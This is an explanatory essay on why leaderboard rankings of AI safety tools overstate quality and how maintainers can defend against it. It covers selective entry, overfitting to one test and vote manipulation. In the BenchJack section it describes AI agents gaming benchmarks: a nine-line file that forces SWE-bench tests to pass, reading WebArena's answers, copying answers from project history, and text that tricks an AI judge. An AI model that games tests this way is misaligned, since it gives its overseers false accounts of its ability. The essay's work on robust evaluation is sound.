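Corrections for luck work best when makers enter each tool once, report every result and leave the labels alone. But a top place brings users and trust, so makers have reasons not to. Even a maker who follows every rule can get an inflated score by adjusting a tool until it does well on one particular test.

### Four ways a score stops tracking quality

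Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens. They write M for the measure and G for the goal, which is what people really want.

The regressional form comes from noise alone:

M = G + noise

This is the equation for an observed score. For the top entry in a ranking, the effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs even if every tool's maker is honest.

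Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart, in which choosing the highest score also favors lucky tools, can't be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. Both are right, because Bayesian shrinkage can make the winner's estimate correct on average but can't show which of two tools with the same record was lucky.

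In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Suppose a company ranks auditing agents by the number of problems they report per model. Among agents that report between 5 and 20 problems, those that report more may well find more real flaws. But if the top agent reports 300 because it flags every odd sentence, its higher count is no longer evidence that it finds more real flaws.

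In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing the quality behind it. Good auditing agents may write long transcripts because they follow up on leads. If a company tells all its agents to write twice as much, the transcripts get longer but the agents don't find more flaws, so length becomes a worse guide to an agent's quality.

Gaming is adversarial when someone with different goals exploits the choice of measure. For example, AuditBench plants 14 behaviours and allows ten guesses per run. An agent that always guessed the same ten behaviours would succeed in 71% of runs without examining any model, while the best real configuration succeeded in 58%. A ranking of outside makers' tools would therefore need to keep its planted behaviours secret.

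The damage from noise also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is bell-shaped. But if extreme noise is much more common than extreme quality, a higher score can indicate a lower true value among the top scores. A success rate is fairly safe from this because it can't exceed 100%, but a count of reported problems has no upper limit, so one malfunctioning tool could top the ranking by reporting thousands of them.

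### Entering ten times and keeping the best

A maker can enter ten copies of a tool under different names and withdraw all but the top scorer. If the tool's true rate is 60% and each copy is scored on a separate set of 20 labeled cases, the best score again averages about 76%.

This can easily put the wrong tool first. A rival with a true rate of 70% would score lower than a single copy only about 20% of the time, but it would score lower than the best of the ten copies 62% of the time and tie with it another 15%.

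As with different tools, the excess is smaller if luck affects the copies' scores in similar ways. A correlation of 0.9 between their scores reduces it from 16 points to about 5. If the copies all give the same answers to the same cases, the maker gains nothing.

If a maker enters ten variants that differ in quality, the top scorer will tend to be a better tool than the average variant. That part of the gain is legitimate, because finding the best variant is a sensible use of a test. But the published score also includes luck, and the maker had ten chances to be lucky while a rival who entered once had only one.

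### Twenty-seven variants of one model

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found selective entry on Chatbot Arena, a model leaderboard (now called Arena) where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They combined several sets of records covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Some companies tested many unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. According to the conference version of the paper, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

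Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They submitted one of these models twice, as if the copies were different. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But selective entry can exploit ordinary noise. With margins this wide, publishing only the better of two identical entries would raise the published score by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably a real difference.

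The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a boost of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, and that this choice determines the result. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each added about 11 points. This is a small advantage, because a model with an 11-point lead would win only 51.6% of votes against its opponent.

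An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives a rule for how the bias changes with the number of variants, M, and the number of votes for each, n. It works out as

bias ≈ C × √(ln M/n)

where C is a constant. This has the same form as the earlier rule for the luckiest of J tools, and a rough check supports the 11 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal entries is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. If a third of the votes are ties, there is less noise and the figure falls to about 12.

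LMArena is also right that fresh votes remove the bias, because votes cast after the choice could not have influenced it. If the old votes stay in the average, adding an equal number of fresh ones only halves the bias. LMArena said that if more than ten models were tested in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release.

This defence doesn't work for safety tools with few labels. Dividing the number of labels by 100 makes the bias ten times larger. If a maker picks the best of 50 entries that all have a true rate of 60%, that entry's score is about 2 points too high with 3,000 labels per entry, but about 19 points too high with 30. Fresh labels also arrive slowly. A tool chosen on 30 labels would need 270 more to cut the bias to a tenth of its size.

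Private entries also give makers more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of the leaderboard's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They separately trained one model on a mixture that was 70% leaderboard data and another version without that data. On ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, the first had a win rate of 49.9% and the second 23.5%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, so this doesn't show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. Still, the result suggests that a maker who sees many of a test's cases can tune a tool to that kind of case.

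Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. The limit alone would leave a lot of luck in a ranking of safety tools. With 20 labels per entry, the best of three tools with true scores of 60% would score about 9 points too high on average. Publishing every score is more useful, because readers can pool the results or correct for the number of tries.

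### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a maker tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many variants a maker could have tried without making luck a plausible explanation for a published lead. They assume that the maker tried k variants, all exactly as good as a rival model, and calculate the chance that the best one would lead by at least the published margin. The answer is the largest k that keeps this chance at 5% or less.

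The effect of trying many variants depends on how similar they are. In the example scenarios, 27 related variants have the same effect as between 5 and 19 independent ones. One lead would survive up to 17 hidden variants if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, but it would not be convincing if the maker had tried 27.

People can easily use the wrong correlation when judging how much room for luck there is in trying several versions of a tool. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of a small language model on two tests, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. Across the pooled questions, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.90, which suggests that trying five versions leaves little room for luck. But the overall score weighted the two tests equally, so the smaller one produced about 91% of its noise. The versions' results were less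 correlated on that test, and the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the calculation treated the larger test's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

A safety ranking could have the same problem if it averages a large automatic test with a small one labelled by experts. Most of the luck would come from the expert test, so a maker could gain from trying several variants even if the variants behaved almost identically on the automatic test.

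Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even assuming no hidden variants, 391 were too small to be statistically significant. One of the other three stopped being significant at three hidden variants. On a leaderboard this crowded, hidden selection matters for only a few leads, because the rest are not significant to begin with.

The method assumes a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a maker who uses each score to design the next variant.

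### Using one test again and again

A team can overfit a test without trying to cheat. Suppose it repeatedly changes a tool's instructions and keeps each change that raises the test score. After 50 rounds, the tool may include many changes that happened to suit the test cases but don't help on other cases.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives makers less information to overfit. It handles each submission as follows:

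1. Score the new version on the hidden cases.
2. Compare this score with the maker's best published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

The maker therefore learns nothing from small, lucky gains. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder it grows far more slowly, roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

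Blum and Hardt prove an explicit limit. After t submissions scored on n cases, the chance that the published score is more than ε + η away from the best version's true rate is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1)

With 50 labels and ten submissions, even the best choice of η guarantees with 95% confidence only that the score is within 84 percentage points of the truth, which is almost meaningless for a rate between 0 and 100%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points would take about 26,000 labels. If the ten tools are chosen before testing, a standard bound limits the error to 24 points with 50 labels.

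These limits cover the worst case, and the Ladder can still help in ordinary use. Suppose a maker submits ten versions that all have a true rate of 60%, and luck independently affects each version's score on 50 cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, the best score would be about 11 points too high on average. The Ladder with a 10-point step reduces that to about 7. But it also hides many real improvements of less than 10 points, which are the ones most teams make.

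A determined attacker can beat the Ladder when the test is small. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated a data set with 120 cases, about 40 of them for the leaderboard, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The attack submitted a model for each feature, kept the last feature that made the published score jump, and then repeated this with the remaining features. After ten rounds, the model's published error was about 0.4, while its expected error on new data was about 1, no better than guessing. The attack needed roughly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would have stopped it.

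Two later versions of the Ladder add randomness. Chaibub Neto and colleagues publish an average over random resamples of the cases, which makes it harder to see which change raised the score. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score, and proves that the worst-case error then falls faster as the number of labels grows. This guarantee doesn't help with 50 labels either, because for ten submissions and a 5% failure rate, the settings in the proof would require a new version to beat the old one by more than 300 percentage points. Hardt says those settings suit the proof and may not suit practical use.

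Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, let makers tune as much as they like and correct the report afterwards. Their method, SIREN, starts when the maker has finished tuning and frozen a shortlist of versions. It then uses a separate pool of cases:

1. Split the pool at random into two parts.
2. Score every version on the first part, and give higher scorers more weight.
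3. Average the versions' scores on the second part, using those weights.
4. Repeat with more splits and average the results.

Each split uses some cases to set the weights and others to compute the score, so a version that was lucky on the first set gains nothing from that luck on the second. Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 language models on MMLU-Pro. They found that reporting the winner's own score could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether a tuned version was better than the default.

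SIREN's confidence intervals rely on large samples, so they could be unreliable for a tool with 50 labels. The method also estimates a weighted average of the versions' performance rather than how well the top version will do. In the main experiments, each version's weight was proportional to e raised to its score, so a version that scored 80% would get 55% of the weight and one that scored 60% would get 45%. If both versions repeated those scores on the second part, SIREN would report about 71%, close to a plain average. This is a fair estimate for someone who picks between the versions at random with those weights, but most makers would release the better one. Weights that favor the higher scorer more strongly would come closer to that, but the proof doesn't cover always picking the top scorer without further assumptions.

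### Tests that agents can pass without doing the task

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways of getting a high score without doing the work. On ten popular agent benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it only needed to add a nine-line file that changed every test result to a pass. This worked because the benchmark runs its tests in an environment where the agent can leave files, and accepts the results without checking them. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the agent could access the correct answers.

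An agent may find such shortcuts even if its maker never intended it to. The BenchJack paper describes a coding model that had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%. An auditing agent with access to files might find notes about how researchers trained the target, and a red-team tool might produce text that tricks an AI judge into calling an attack a success.

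BenchJack can also repair benchmarks by alternating between attacks and fixes. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of tasks that it could cheat on from nearly 100% to less than 10%. Two of the four had no such tasks left within three rounds. But a test that withstands BenchJack may still be vulnerable to attacks that BenchJack didn't try.

Some tests are faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws, such as missing information or wrong answer keys, in 25.7% of them. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, 42.2%, and about half the problems it reported in them concerned grading. In one benchmark for red-teaming AI agents, it reported major flaws in 12 of the 44 tasks and minor ones in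 another 16.

The agent makes mistakes too. Reviewers checked 56 of the major flaws it reported in 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate applies to the red-teaming benchmark, about 9 of the 12 tasks flagged there have exactly the problem the agent described. The 42.2% figure averages results from very different benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws in 6 of the 200 tasks it checked in one safety benchmark and 197 of 200 in another, so a benchmark's own result is a better guide to its quality than the average.

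Loosely graded tasks do more harm than tasks no tool can pass, because they reward whichever tool exploits the grading. An impossible task wastes a label but affects every tool equally. Excluding flawed tasks changed some models' ranks and increased average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Manipulating the feedback

When a ranking relies on user feedback, a tool's maker can manipulate the labels directly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested false votes on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena and found that roughly a thousand could change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or similar defences.

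Gaming a ranking of safety tools would take far fewer. With the Beta(6,4) prior, ten false successes would raise the estimate for a tool with 12 successes in 20 from 60% to 70%. The same ten would raise the estimate for a tool with 600 successes in 1,000 by only 0.4 percentage points. The table shows how several tactics could change a tool's estimate.

| Tactic | Honest record | Record after the tactic | Change in estimate |
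|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten false successes | 12 of 20 | 22 of 30 | 60% to 70% |
| Submitting only easy cases | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 60% to 80% |
| Adding 30 trivial but true findings | 12 of 20 | 42 of 50 | 60% to 80% |
| Stopping after a lucky start | 12 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 60% to 70% |
| Re-registering under a new name | 30 of 60 | No labels | 51% to 60% |

Each of these tactics needs its own defence. Shrinkage doesn't prevent any of them, because it treats every label as honest and every new name as a new tool.

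The best protection against false votes is labellers who have no stake in the result and don't know which tool they are judging. But they cost money, so the ranking will have fewer labels and noisier scores. Outsiders may also misjudge a problem that the tool's users understand well.

To stop makers from choosing easy cases, the maintainers of the ranking can assign cases at random. Suppose a tool gets 90% of easy cases right and 40% of hard ones. If 40% of all cases are easy, random assignment gives it an average score of 60%, rather than the 90% it would average if its maker chose only easy cases. Random assignment is unfair to specialised tools, which may get cases they weren't built for. Separate rankings for different kinds of case would help, but each would have fewer labels. Random assignment also requires a shared pool of cases, and companies may not want to share their confidential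 models.

Reporting trivial findings can raise a tool's score only if every finding counts separately. The maintainers can instead limit the number of findings, or give each case one label for whether the tool found the most serious known problem. With one label per case, someone has to decide which problem is the most serious, and a tool gets no credit for finding a second important one.

Fixing the number of labels in advance and publishing all of them prevents a tool's maker from stopping when the score happens to be high. If a tool has a true rate of 60% and its maker can stop at any point between 10 and 40 labels, the maker has about a 19% chance of being able to stop with a score of at least 80%. With exactly 40 labels, the chance of such a score is less than 1%. The drawback of a fixed number is that some labels go to tools whose quality is already clear.

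Re-registering is harder to prevent. The maintainers can require each maker to keep one identity and link every new version of a tool to its old record. But that penalises a maker who has fixed a bad tool, and it excludes researchers who need to stay anonymous. A compromise is to reduce the weight of old labels after a major rewrite. If they count for a quarter of their original weight, the record of 30 out of 60 gives the new version an estimate of 54%, between the old version's 51% and a newcomer's 60%.

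If the maintainers can't verify identities, they can start every new name lower. With a Beta(5,5) prior, a new name starts at 50%. A tool with 30 successes in 60 also has an estimate of 50%, so it gains nothing by changing its name. The lower start also penalizes honest newcomers, since one that gets nine of its first ten right would have an estimate of 70% instead of 75%.

Makers should also have to declare every entry before it is scored, with a limit on the number of entries and no withdrawals. This prevents them from publishing one good result and hiding nine bad ones. These rules may discourage useful experiments, so makers need a separate practice set whose scores don't count toward the ranking.

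Private, fresh cases are the strongest defence against tuning a tool to the test, and maintainers can also use them for the retest before a promotion. They are expensive because experts have to build and label new ones as the old ones become familiar. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test, which the benchmark audit suggests are common. Maintainers can reduce this problem by having independent reviewers check the cases before use, and by publishing each set after replacing it.
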